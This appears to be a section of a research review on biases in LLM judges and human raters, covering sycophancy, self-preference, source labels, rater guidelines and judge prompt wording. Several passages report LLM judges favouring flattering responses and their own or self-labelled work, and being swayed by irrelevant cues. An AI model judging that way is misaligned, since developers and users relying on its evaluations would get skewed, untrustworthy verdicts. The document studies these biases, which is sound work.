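*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models judged the same altered responses. To test sycophancy, the researchers generated 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o answered each question. A language model then rewrote each answer to agree more with the user, and rewrote that version to remove the added agreement. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be similar in both.

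Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the sycophantic version in about 50% of pairs. The LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it in about 75% to 85%. With 100 pairs, the human figure could be off by about 10 percentage points, which is too little to explain the gap. The four reward models in the study chose the sycophantic version at close to the human rate.

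The human result doesn't show that people are free of sycophancy bias. If the flattery made the responses worse, people should have chosen the sycophantic version less than half the time. Some of the flattery was also crude, as in one example that begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" People may respond differently to subtler agreement, and raters did favour the more agreeable response in the datasets Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed.

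JudgeBiasBench's sycophancy figures are much smaller. Adding agreement to the worse response overturned 8.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts. In that test, the bias has to outweigh a real difference in quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to keep the substance of both responses the same, so even a weak preference for agreement could decide the verdict. Both results could hold if sycophancy bias often decides close comparisons but less often makes a judge choose a clearly worse response. The bias could still matter a great deal in training, where a developer may compare two similar responses from the same model.

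The same study tested length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness. The LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness, preferring wordy or vague versions more often than people did. People also liked lists, so the judges' preference for them differed less from human judgement.

### Self-preference

If a judge chooses its own response over another model's 70% of the time, it may be biased or its responses may be better. To measure self-preference, researchers have to separate these possibilities. They can do this with questions that have checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes work that uses such questions to distinguish harmful self-preference from a justified preference for better answers. This doesn't work for open-ended writing, which has no answer key.

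Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared responses of roughly equal quality. Twenty models each answered the same 100 questions. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every response from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two responses as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equal responses that included one of its own, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers counted a choice only if the model picked the same response both times.

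They also measured how often each model picked a designated response in equal pairs written by other models. Its self-preference is the difference between these rates:

self-preference = rate of choosing its own response − rate of choosing a designated response by another model

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response in 74.1% of pairs and a designated response by another model in 43.4%. The difference, 30.7 percentage points, is its self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias in the opposite direction, at −22.9 points. Eight models favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses and three were close to zero. A judge that scores near zero isn't always fair. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.1, but it chose a designated response in both orders only 0.7% of the time, which suggests that the order of the responses decided most of its verdicts.

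The method depends on the "equal" responses being equal in quality. Three experts grouped 1,000 responses by quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic classification on 79.8% of pairs. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, but some "equal" responses may still differ in quality. If GPT-5-Chat and Gemini both underrate something LongCat does well, LongCat's preference for its own responses may be partly justified.

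Subtracting the second rate doesn't remove general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. If a judge always prefers the shorter response and also writes the shortest responses, it will choose its own every time. In pairs by other models, the designated response will be the shorter one about half the time, so the judge will have a self-preference of about 50 points without recognising its own writing. That judge would still give itself an unfair advantage, but hiding who wrote each response wouldn't help.

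*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each received a list of 200 one-sentence story elements, such as events and characters, and chose 20 that would work well together. Each model did this 30 times. The models then judged all 300 selections, without being told which model had made each one, on seven-point scales for originality, coherence and two other qualities.

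Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than those of other models. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. A simplified version is:

self-preference = (judge's score for its own work − its score for others' work) − (other judges' gap for the same work)

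Suppose a judge gives its own work 6 and others' work 5, while the other judges give the same work 5.5 and 4.5. Both gaps are 1 point, so the judge's self-preference is zero.

After these adjustments, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 accounted for this result, but they barely distinguished between selections. At least 81% of their scores on each quality were one of two adjacent numbers. Without these two models, the average was 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

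Another version of the analysis, which allowed self-preference to vary between judges, found large differences. An average near zero could therefore combine judges that favour themselves with others that do the opposite, as in the study by Yang and colleagues. The selections also contained no writing by the judges, so the experiment can't rule out that judges prefer their own prose.

Chae and colleagues cite another 2026 estimate that about 90% of measured self-preference comes from judges' uncertainty about quality. A judge that guesses because it can't tell which response is better will sometimes pick its own worse response, and a simple test will count that as self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* also cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family and models that behave similarly to them, so choosing a judge from another developer may not remove the bias entirely.

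### Source labels, authority and majority opinion

Telling a judge who wrote something can bias its scores even when it otherwise shows no self-preference. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues used pairs of selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one made by that judge and one by another model. They labelled each selection "your own selection" in some runs and "another language model" in others, regardless of who had made it. Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale under the "own" label than under the "other" label. The selection's actual source had no significant effect.

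All ten judges scored selections higher when they were labeled as the judge's own work than when they were labeled as the work of others. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised scores for the "own" label and lowered them for the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only raised scores for the "own" label, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the "other" label, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores for both labels.

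The researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. These effects matter most when the prompt identifies the work as the model's own, for example when a developer asks a model to review and improve its own draft. Ordinary tests usually don't show the judge who wrote a response.

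In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested other labels and cues. Seven judges scored answers to 4,500 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, with and without favourable or unfavourable cues. The table shows how the cues changed Llama 3.1 8B's scores, which averaged 5.84 for the original answers.

| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
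| Source | "GPT-4:" before the answer | +0.01 | "GPT-2:" before the answer | −0.38 |
| Majority | 92% of reviewers found it helpful | −0.46 | 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful | −1.56 |
| Authority | Academic-style citation added | +0.02 | Marks saying citations are missing | −0.79 |
| Revision | Described as carefully revised | +0.77 | Described as unreviewed AI output | −0.57 |

Unfavourable cues affected all seven judges much more than favourable ones did. They lowered average scores by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues raised average scores by at most 0.24 points, even though this average excluded the majority cue and a cue about the author's identity, which both lowered Llama's scores. Llama may have treated praise from other reviewers as an attempt to influence it, but the experiment didn't test this.

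JudgeBiasBench tested some of the same cues in pairwise comparisons. The four strongest judges in its table reversed at most 10.6% of their correct verdicts when the worse response had citations, and up to 22.6% when told that most people preferred that response. A test of only whether citations help a response would miss the effect Xu and colleagues found when they marked citations as missing.

Lowering a score after a bad review can be reasonable, because if 87% of reviewers really found an answer unhelpful, that is some evidence about its quality. Xu and colleagues therefore checked whether people would react to the same kinds of cue. Three computer science graduate students compared 250 altered answers with the originals for the majority, authority, revision and author identity cues, using a five-point scale on which 3 meant equal quality. Their average overall ratings were between 2.96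 and 2.99, and statistical tests ruled out an average shift as large as 0.3 points.

The cues therefore seemed to have almost no effect on the students, but the students had an easier task than the LLM judges. They saw both versions together and could tell that only the added text differed, whereas each LLM judge scored one version at a time. It would have been fairer to have different people score each version. The check also left out source labels, so it doesn't conflict with Marco and colleagues' finding that knowing an AI wrote a text changed people's scores.

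### Bias inside the judge

Xu and colleagues also looked for traces of these biases inside three of the judges (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B). A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. They compared the hidden states for original answers with those for versions carrying a cue, focusing on cases where the cue had changed the score. They used the typical difference as the "bias direction" for each type of cue.

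They then tested whether these directions could cause biased scores. When they added the direction for an unfavourable cue to the hidden state for an unaltered answer, the judge scored the answer as if it contained the cue. Subtracting the direction when the answer did contain the cue brought the score back close to normal. Random changes of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect, so the result wasn't just due to disturbing the model.

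The researchers might have found a general direction for "give a lower score" rather than one for a particular bias. To check, they swapped in the direction for a different cue. Its effect was 2 to 2.5 times smaller than the matching direction's but 2.8 to 4.5 times larger than a random direction's. The representations of the biases therefore seem to overlap partly. The experiment shows that changing these directions is enough to change scores, but not that the judge normally relies on them when it responds to a cue.

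The hidden states also helped to predict when an unfavourable cue would lower a score. On three benchmarks not used to find the directions, a simple predictor that used the hidden states had an AUC of 0.82. This means that, given one answer whose score fell and one whose score didn't, it would rate the first as more likely to fall 82% of the time. An LLM that saw only the text had an AUC of 0.63. People who use a commercial judge through its public interface generally can't apply the predictor, because they can't access the model's hidden states.

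## How do written guidelines change what human raters say?

Rater guidelines set out what to look for in a response and whose standard to apply. Raters may be asked for their own view, as in "Which response would you rather receive?", or given a rule to apply, such as "Fail the response if it gives financial advice." The choice affects how often raters agree and how to interpret their disagreement.

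### Inviting a view or imposing one

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish between descriptive and prescriptive guidelines. Descriptive guidelines encourage raters to apply their own beliefs, so the ratings work like a detailed opinion survey. Prescriptive guidelines spell out one belief for every rater to apply. A researcher studying how people's ideas of hate speech differ needs descriptive guidelines, while a social media company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

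Under prescriptive guidelines, disagreement means that a rater made a mistake or that the guidelines are unclear, and the developer can fix either. Under descriptive guidelines, disagreement may reflect a real difference in belief or a careless rater, and the developer can't tell which from the ratings alone. Taking a majority vote discards the minority opinions that descriptive guidelines are meant to record. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets don't commit to either approach, so they neither survey opinion properly nor apply one standard consistently.

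Both approaches have practical problems. A representative survey may need dozens or hundreds of raters for each item. Prescriptive guidelines require someone to choose which belief to impose, and they never cover every case, so raters use their own judgement for the rest.

The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions for labelling the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

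| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement, like Cohen's kappa, but works for more than two raters. Raters agreed more only when they were given the detailed guidelines. With the short definition, they agreed about as little as when they were asked for their personal feelings.

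The table also lets us roughly estimate how often raters used each label. With two labels, Fleiss' kappa takes chance agreement to be p² + (1 − p)², where p is one label's share of all ratings. Solving for p gives the less common label about 20% of ratings in the personal-feelings group and 17% in the detailed-guidelines group. If it was the same label in both groups, the guidelines made raters agree more on which posts should get that label, without much changing how often they used it.

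A higher kappa doesn't rule out a bias that the raters share. Also, the experiment used tweets, and people may react differently to guidelines for rating AI responses.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose which of two answers they would prefer to receive. The instructions avoided suggesting that a more personalized answer was better. Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later and chose the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Some of this inconsistency may come from raters who had no settled opinion.

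*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) instead had six raters judge from an assigned viewpoint. They read a description of a target user and decided which of two responses to a coding request would serve that user better. Under the instructions, correctness was not the criterion, so a rater who chose a faulty answer because it suited the user's way of working would have followed them correctly. But the raters still had to guess what the user would want, so their own views could influence the result.

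### Guidelines from four developers

When Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF dataset, it largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that the crowdworkers talked to a model and repeatedly chose between two responses. They chose the more helpful and honest response in ordinary conversations, and the more harmful one in conversations where they tried to provoke harmful behaviour.

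Anthropic also didn't select raters for agreement with its researchers. It judged its most productive crowdworkers, about 20 people who had supplied roughly 80% of the data, mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. The researchers hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". They later found that they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices between two responses.

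The guidelines did include one firm instruction, that "lying isn't helpful". But Anthropic didn't expect raters to do much fact-checking, and the raters often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work.

OpenAI controlled its raters more closely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the screening test the company used to hire about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked model responses, and OpenAI compared their answers with those of its researchers. The cut-off was about 75% agreement, though OpenAI applied it flexibly.

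The contractors were then given detailed instructions to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If one response gives full instructions for something dangerous and the other declines, a rater should prefer the first under the training priorities, but usually the second under the evaluation priorities.

The evaluation guidelines also allowed raters to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness in some cases. The response had to be much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task could not be in a high-stakes area such as medical advice. For borderline cases, even these prescriptive guidelines relied on personal preference, telling raters to ask which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

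OpenAI's screening may have done little to increase agreement among its raters. The screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate, unscreened group agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening could still have brought the contractors closer to the researchers' views, which was its purpose.

DeepMind divided the task into 23 short rules for its chatbot Sparrow (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). Raters could understand each rule on its own. Each participant saw one rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to make the model break it, and then decided whether it had. Some rules had exceptions. For example, general questions about investment were acceptable.

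In a separate task, raters chose the best of several responses. Sparrow's training therefore used both the raters' own preferences and their judgments about whether the model had broken the rules they were given. Raters disagreed about whether a rule had been broken, even after a tutorial and comprehension checks. Glaese and colleagues explain that some requirements were ambiguous and that raters often lacked the knowledge to judge whether evidence supported a claim. The procedure could also have biased the ratings, because someone who has just tried to make a chatbot fail may be more likely to see a failure.

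NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 guidelines cover more of the details that affect a comparison. The dataset, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, released, contains 40,476 comparisons. Raters first score each response from 1 to 5 on five axes:

- correctness and completeness
- coherence and clarity
- simple or complex language
- succinct or verbose language
- overall helpfulness

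Raters then choose the better response and say how much better it is. Overall helpfulness matters most, followed by correctness, clarity, length and complexity. The guidelines generally favour responses that are easier to read because of lists, tables or other formatting. If two responses are tied, raters should slightly prefer the shorter one.

Under these rules, a preference for useful lists isn't style bias, but a preference for the longer of two tied responses is length bias.

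The HelpSteer3 raters' high agreement, a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, doesn't show how well the guidelines made people agree, because Wang and colleagues removed much of the disagreement first. Each pair had three to five raters, and the researchers kept only the three scores that were closest together. They dropped the pair if those scores differed by more than two points. If five raters gave −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3, where negative scores favour response 1, the researchers would keep 2, 2 and 3 and discard the scores from the two raters who preferred response 1.

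Raters' training may matter as well as the written guidelines. The raters for general, science and coding tasks, managed by the company Scale AI, mostly expressed clear preferences. Another company, Translated, managed the raters for multilingual tasks, whose overall preferences were more often close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, but the multilingual tasks may also have been easier, leaving smaller differences between responses.

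### When is a rating wrong?

A rater might mark a joke as offensive when the developer thinks it is harmless. Whether the rating is wrong depends on why the developer asked for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designer's judgement, supplying evidence and exercising authority. The table divides evidence into facts and community views, because what counts as an error differs between them.

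| Role | Example question | What makes a rating wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designer's judgement | "Which best fits company policy?" | The designer would have answered differently |
| Evidence about facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | The answer is factually incorrect |
| Evidence about community views | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | The answer misjudges what the community thinks |
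| Exercising authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | The answer isn't a reasonable response to the question |

If the raters' job is to extend the developer's judgement, the developer can overrule their ratings. If their job is to supply evidence, a rating the developer disagrees with is a reason to reconsider. If they have authority, their ratings count like votes, even if the developer remains unconvinced. Coyne argues that raters can have this authority only as members of a random or representative group, and only if the developer agrees to give it to them.

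Raters can also provide evidence about community views by giving their own opinions as part of a representative sample. The error to look for is then an unrepresentative sample rather than an unusual opinion.

A developer's quality checks should match the raters' role. If raters are meant to apply the designer's judgement, it makes sense to compare their ratings with the designer's own answers. Agreement between raters is also a useful check in that case, and for factual questions. It is a poor check when raters represent a public that disagrees, because removing raters who differ from the majority makes the ratings less representative.

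Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extending the designer's judgement, because OpenAI said it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. He classifies Anthropic's and DeepMind's raters as suppliers of evidence. Sparrow fits less neatly, since its raters supplied evidence about whether the model had followed rules that DeepMind wrote.

Many guidelines don't make the rater's role clear. InstructGPT's raters had to judge whether responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could have applied OpenAI's idea of harm, the public's or their own. He suggests that such ambiguity may help explain low agreement between raters.

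He also criticizes Anthropic for discussing hard cases with its raters on Slack, which he thinks made their judgements less independent. Anthropic says it used the Slack channel to check that pay was fair and to hear about problems, so this criticism is less well supported.

Coyne recommends giving raters different roles for different questions. Raters with relevant expertise could supply evidence about whether a medical dose is correct, while the chatbot's tone could follow the developer's own preferences. For political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a disputed election, he recommends giving a representative group the authority to decide.

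### Labelling features and judging violations

Raters may judge the same item differently depending on whether they know that a rule applies to it. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's dog policy and rules for forum comments. Each policy listed three forbidden features. A dog, for example, broke the policy if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. The researchers collected 2,000 photos or comments for each policy, and 20 crowdworkers labelled each item under each set of instructions.

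One group of crowdworkers said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a rater reported at least one feature. Another group read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then said which features justified their decision. In principle, both methods should give the same verdicts, because the rule depends only on those features.

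The feature labels implied more violations for all four rules. The average excess was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The average absolute gap per item was about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and dogs. Zewe's MIT News article about the experiment, *Study*, gives a range from 8% for clothing to 20% for dogs.

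The scoring method could explain part of this gap. If a rater wrongly reports each feature 5% of the time, independently, they will report at least one feature in about 14% of items that have none. But raters who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

Those raters had already given a verdict, so they may have adjusted their feature labels to match it. To check this, the researchers changed the question order for part of the data. The verdicts did not differ significantly between the two orders.

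The difference also remained when the researchers gave raters more context but not the rule, for example by asking them to consider whether clothes would suit an office or school. It was often larger for doubtful cases. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 63% of the meals where at least 20% of the feature-based verdicts disagreed.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone, but they didn't test this. The large gap for meals is hard to explain this way, because rejecting a plate of food doesn't obviously harm anyone.

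The researchers then trained models to predict violations, using either the feature labels or the direct verdicts. They tested the models on new items, treating the verdicts of people who knew the rule as correct. Models trained on feature labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations. The loss in accuracy was about the same as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

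For forum comments, the method of collecting labels affected accuracy more than the choice between two language models. Training the smaller model on direct verdicts instead of feature labels improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the feature labels and using the larger model improved accuracy by 2.1%.

These comparisons assume that the direct verdicts are the right target. Balagopalan and colleagues say it is an open question whether people should establish the facts before reaching a verdict. A developer who wants a rule applied literally might prefer the feature labels, because the direct verdicts may be too lenient.

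The researchers didn't test whether this effect occurs with AI responses. If it does, raters would identify more violations when asked "Does this response contain financial advice?" than when asked "Does this response break the rule against financial advice?" A model trained on the answers to the first question could become too cautious. But if raters are lenient because they are reluctant to harm a person, they may be less lenient towards a chatbot.

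Balagopalan and colleagues also use the terms "prescriptive" and "descriptive" differently from the earlier paper by Röttger and colleagues. In that paper, deciding whether a post meets a detailed definition of hate speech is prescriptive because everyone must use the same definition. Balagopalan and colleagues call this task descriptive because raters are still identifying a feature rather than deciding whether a post broke a rule.

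### Experiments with AI responses

Researchers could measure how guidelines change ratings of AI responses by randomly assigning raters different guidelines for the same responses. Such experiments appear to be rare. Coyne lists the effect of instructions on raters as a question that still needs empirical work.

Comparing existing datasets is a poor way to measure the effect of guidelines, because the tasks and raters usually differ too. For example, HelpSteer3's coding guidelines included checking whether code had enough comments and followed standard styles. Raters mentioned length or detail in 38.0% of their explanations for coding tasks, compared with 31.3% for general tasks, and Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the guidelines. But the coding raters also had software engineering experience and judged longer responses, so the guidelines may not be the cause.

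A simpler instruction probably had a larger effect on what raters wrote. HelpSteer3 limited explanations of preferences to one or two sentences, while its predecessor had no such limit. The average length of an explanation fell from 483 characters to 215, and the share mentioning helpfulness fell from 39.2% to 16.5%. Raters may still have preferred the same responses and only left out some of their reasons.

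Glaese and colleagues report that specific rules produced more targeted judgements than general ones and made it possible to train reward models more efficiently. Developers can see from a targeted judgement which rule a response broke, but the judgement can still be biased.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test of instructions. Human raters received the same wording and criteria with a scale of 0–5, 0–10 or 0–100, on six benchmarks including MT-Bench. Humans and LLM judges agreed most closely on the 0–5 scale. This is evidence about the choice of scale, but the study didn't test the effect of changing the criteria.

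There is also little evidence about whether question order affects ratings. Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant effect, but they cite an older study in which jurors were less likely to convict if they first estimated the probability of guilt. Order could matter for AI responses because InstructGPT and HelpSteer3 raters scored each response before ranking or comparing them. HelpSteer3 also requires the final preference to be consistent with the helpfulness scores, so if a confident tone raises a response's helpfulness score, that bias will carry over into the preference.

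## How do the wording and detail of a prompt change an LLM judge's ratings?

The effect of instructions is cheaper to test on an LLM judge than on human raters, because a researcher can change one part of the judge prompt and run it again on the same responses. For the question about the Moon, the parts might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | "Rate this response to a question about the Moon." |
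| Criteria | "A good response is accurate and explains the cause." |
| Scale | "1 = very poor, 5 = excellent" |
| Examples | A sample response with the score it should get |
| Output format | "Give only the score, as a whole number." |

Some judge prompts also include the correct answer, a warning about a particular bias or a persona.

### Detailed prompts and leniency

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (October 2026) compared 60 designs for a judge that marks answers correct or incorrect in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, combining ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Every design judged the same 600 answers, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on many subjects. The judges saw each question, Gemini's answer and the correct answer.

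The basic prompt contained a minimal instruction. The short detailed prompt added more guidance and four examples, and the long one added principles, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples.

Average accuracy across the 60 designs was 96.5%. The prompt hardly affected accuracy, but it did affect leniency, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured as the share of a judge's errors that were wrong passes (incorrect answers marked correct). The numbers of wrong passes and wrong fails below are calculated from their error counts and leniency figures, with about 12,000 verdicts for each prompt.

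| Prompt | Accuracy | Leniency | Wrong passes | Wrong fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96.6% | 81.3% | 330 | 76 |
| Short | 96.8% | 73.3% | 283 | 103 |
| Long | 96.0% | 52.4% | 249 | 226 |

With the long prompt, wrong passes fell by only a quarter and wrong fails tripled, so the drop in leniency from 81.3% to 52.4% overstates how much better the prompt is at stopping bad answers. Leniency here is the share of a judge's errors that are wrong passes, so it falls when wrong fails increase, even if just as many bad answers pass. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, made 22 wrong passes with each prompt, but its wrong fails rose from 9 with the basic prompt to 56 with the long one, so its leniency fell from 71.0% to 28.2%. Across all ten models, the share of answers that passed fell by only about 1.9 percentage points.

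The long prompt also set a stricter standard, and this, rather than its length, may have changed the verdicts. It told judges to fail an answer if any required part was wrong or missing, and to check the reasoning as well as the final answer. A judge told only to decide whether an answer is correct could reasonably pass one that reaches the right number through a faulty step, but the long prompt requires a fail. A long prompt that listed reasons to excuse mistakes might have made the judges more lenient.

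Some of the fails counted as wrong may have been justified. When at least 90% of the designs agreed on an answer, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the majority verdict as the truth. If six or fewer designs noticed a real flaw that the rest missed, they counted those designs as wrong. This rule labelled 553 of the 600 answers, and they labelled the other 47 by hand. Of the 150 wrong fails that the long prompt added, 125 were on answers labelled by majority. On the 47 labelled by hand, the long prompt raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.3%.

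Using the majority verdict as the correct label also inflates the average accuracy. All 60 designs gave the same verdict on 429 answers, so they were all counted as correct there. On the 47 answers they disagreed about most, which were labelled by hand, average accuracy was 64.4%.

### Similar accuracy, opposite errors

Averaged over their prompts and reasoning levels, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 96.4% accurate and Claude Sonnet 5 was 96.3% accurate. DeepSeek made 57 wrong passes and 72 wrong fails, while Claude made 105 wrong passes and 28 wrong fails. Someone screening answers with Claude would therefore let through nearly twice as many bad answers as with DeepSeek, but reject fewer than half as many good ones.

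Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most lenient judge, and 97.2% of its errors were passing answers that should have failed. Another Gemini model had written all the answers, so Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that something like self-preference may have contributed. They can't confirm this because the study included no answers from other developers' models.

Two judge designs that differed only in the model disagreed on 4.1% of all answers, on average, but on 36.5% of the 47 ambiguous ones. The second figure was bound to be high, because the researchers classed answers as ambiguous when the designs disagreed about them, so it is more informative to compare it with the effects of other changes. On the same 47 answers, changing only the prompt reversed 17.5% of verdicts, and changing only the reasoning effort reversed 13.5%. Reasoning effort had no significant effect on accuracy or leniency, so many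 of its reversals were probably noise, and many of those caused by the prompt may have been too.

### Rewording and absolute wording

An LLM judge can pick a different winner when its prompt is reworded. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two LLM judges compared responses to ten questions, 20 times with each of two prompts. One prompt began by calling the judge impartial, and the other asked it to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator. In 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question, the response that won most often changed with the prompt. The rewording may not explain all five changes, because the second prompt also included step-by-step instructions, and the winner can change by chance when two responses win about equally often.

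Absolute words in the criteria may shift ratings more consistently. Suppose a response earns 5 out of 5 only if it is "entirely accurate". Most people would probably give the Moon answer a 5, but a very literal judge might not, because the Moon's slight apparent wobble lets people on Earth see about 59% of its surface over time.

LLM judges may sometimes give lower scores than people because they read the rating criteria more literally. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch gave three LLM judges written criteria, with no examples, for rating essays, dialogues and AI responses (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 2026). On six of the seven datasets with graded scales, all three judges gave lower average scores than the human raters. The difference was largest for essays by people learning English, where 36.3% of the human ratings were at level 4 or 5, compared with no more than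 4.2% of any LLM judge's ratings. The top level for grammar was labelled "native-like". The judges may have taken this literally, while people used it for essays that were very good for a learner.

The researchers didn't test this by rewording the criteria, and they list other explanations, including a general reluctance to give top scores. The human raters also followed each dataset's original instructions, which may have contained conventions the judges never saw. Rounding explains a little of the difference for the essays. Nearly half of the average human scores fell exactly halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded these up, which raised the human average by about 0.23 levels.

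More explicit wording doesn't necessarily make judges equally strict. In an example from *Judging the Judges* (2026), a child refuses to donate bone marrow, and the rubric required the response to state that nobody should override the refusal. The response instead argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini scored the response 4.99, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored it 1.96.

Clarifying a rubric may make LLM judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a language model rewrote the parts of a rubric on which five LLM judges had disagreed. The judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with human raters. The model based its rewrite on the judges' own verdicts and explanations rather than human labels, so it had no information about what the human raters meant by the criteria.

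### Score labels and scales

The symbols used for scores can affect an LLM judge's ratings. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) gave five models the same responses and a description of each score from 1 to 5. They then replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, or changed the order of the descriptions.

Writing the scores as Roman numerals changed 16.5% of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses that people had also scored. Those scores moved by an average of 1.15 points. Listing the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 changed 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores and 46.2% of those from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. All five models tested are now old, but these results show that a score can change even when the response and the standard stay the same.

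Such a change doesn't always make a judge less accurate. The researchers measured how closely each judge's scores correlated with reference scores on four datasets, using two types of correlation. With Roman numerals, seven of GPT-4o's eight correlations rose slightly, while 18 of the 24 correlations for DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B fell. GPT-4o's gains were larger on the two datasets where GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, had supplied the reference scores. Where people had supplied them, no gain reached 0.01. These results give developers little reason to switch to Roman numerals.

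LLM judges may misread a rating scale that includes negative numbers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate the toxicity of 521 sentences on four scales, then converted every score to a 1–7 scale and compared it with the average of 15 people's ratings. On a scale from −3 to 3, the judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points. On the other scales, the average bias was 0.10 to 0.13 points, ignoring its direction. They suggest that judges read 0 as "neutral" rather than halfway between harmless and very toxic. If a judge gives a harmless sentence 0 for this reason, the score converts to 4 on the 1–7 scale.

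Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, found a similar problem with negative numbers when five models rated the toxicity of online comments. The models also rated the political leaning of news sentences and the sentiment of film reviews. Across 16 scales, changing the number of points, allowing decimals or adding negative numbers moved scores by about a tenth of the scale on average, and about 20% of texts moved to a different third of it.

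Some of that movement is unavoidable when the number of points on the scale changes. If a text merits a score 70% of the way up the scale, a judge limited to three whole numbers has to put it at 50% or 100%. Adding negative numbers doesn't force this rounding.

The two studies differ on whether more detailed prompts help. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that a long prompt reduced the problem with the −3 to 3 scale, while Jo and colleagues found that adding a rubric didn't make scores less sensitive to the scale. This may be because the long prompt explained what each score meant, whereas the rubrics split toxicity, sentiment and political leaning into separate aspects, which can clarify what to look for without clarifying which score to give.

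The required output format can matter as well, as Jha's test of one judge with two answer formats showed.

### Examples and model answers

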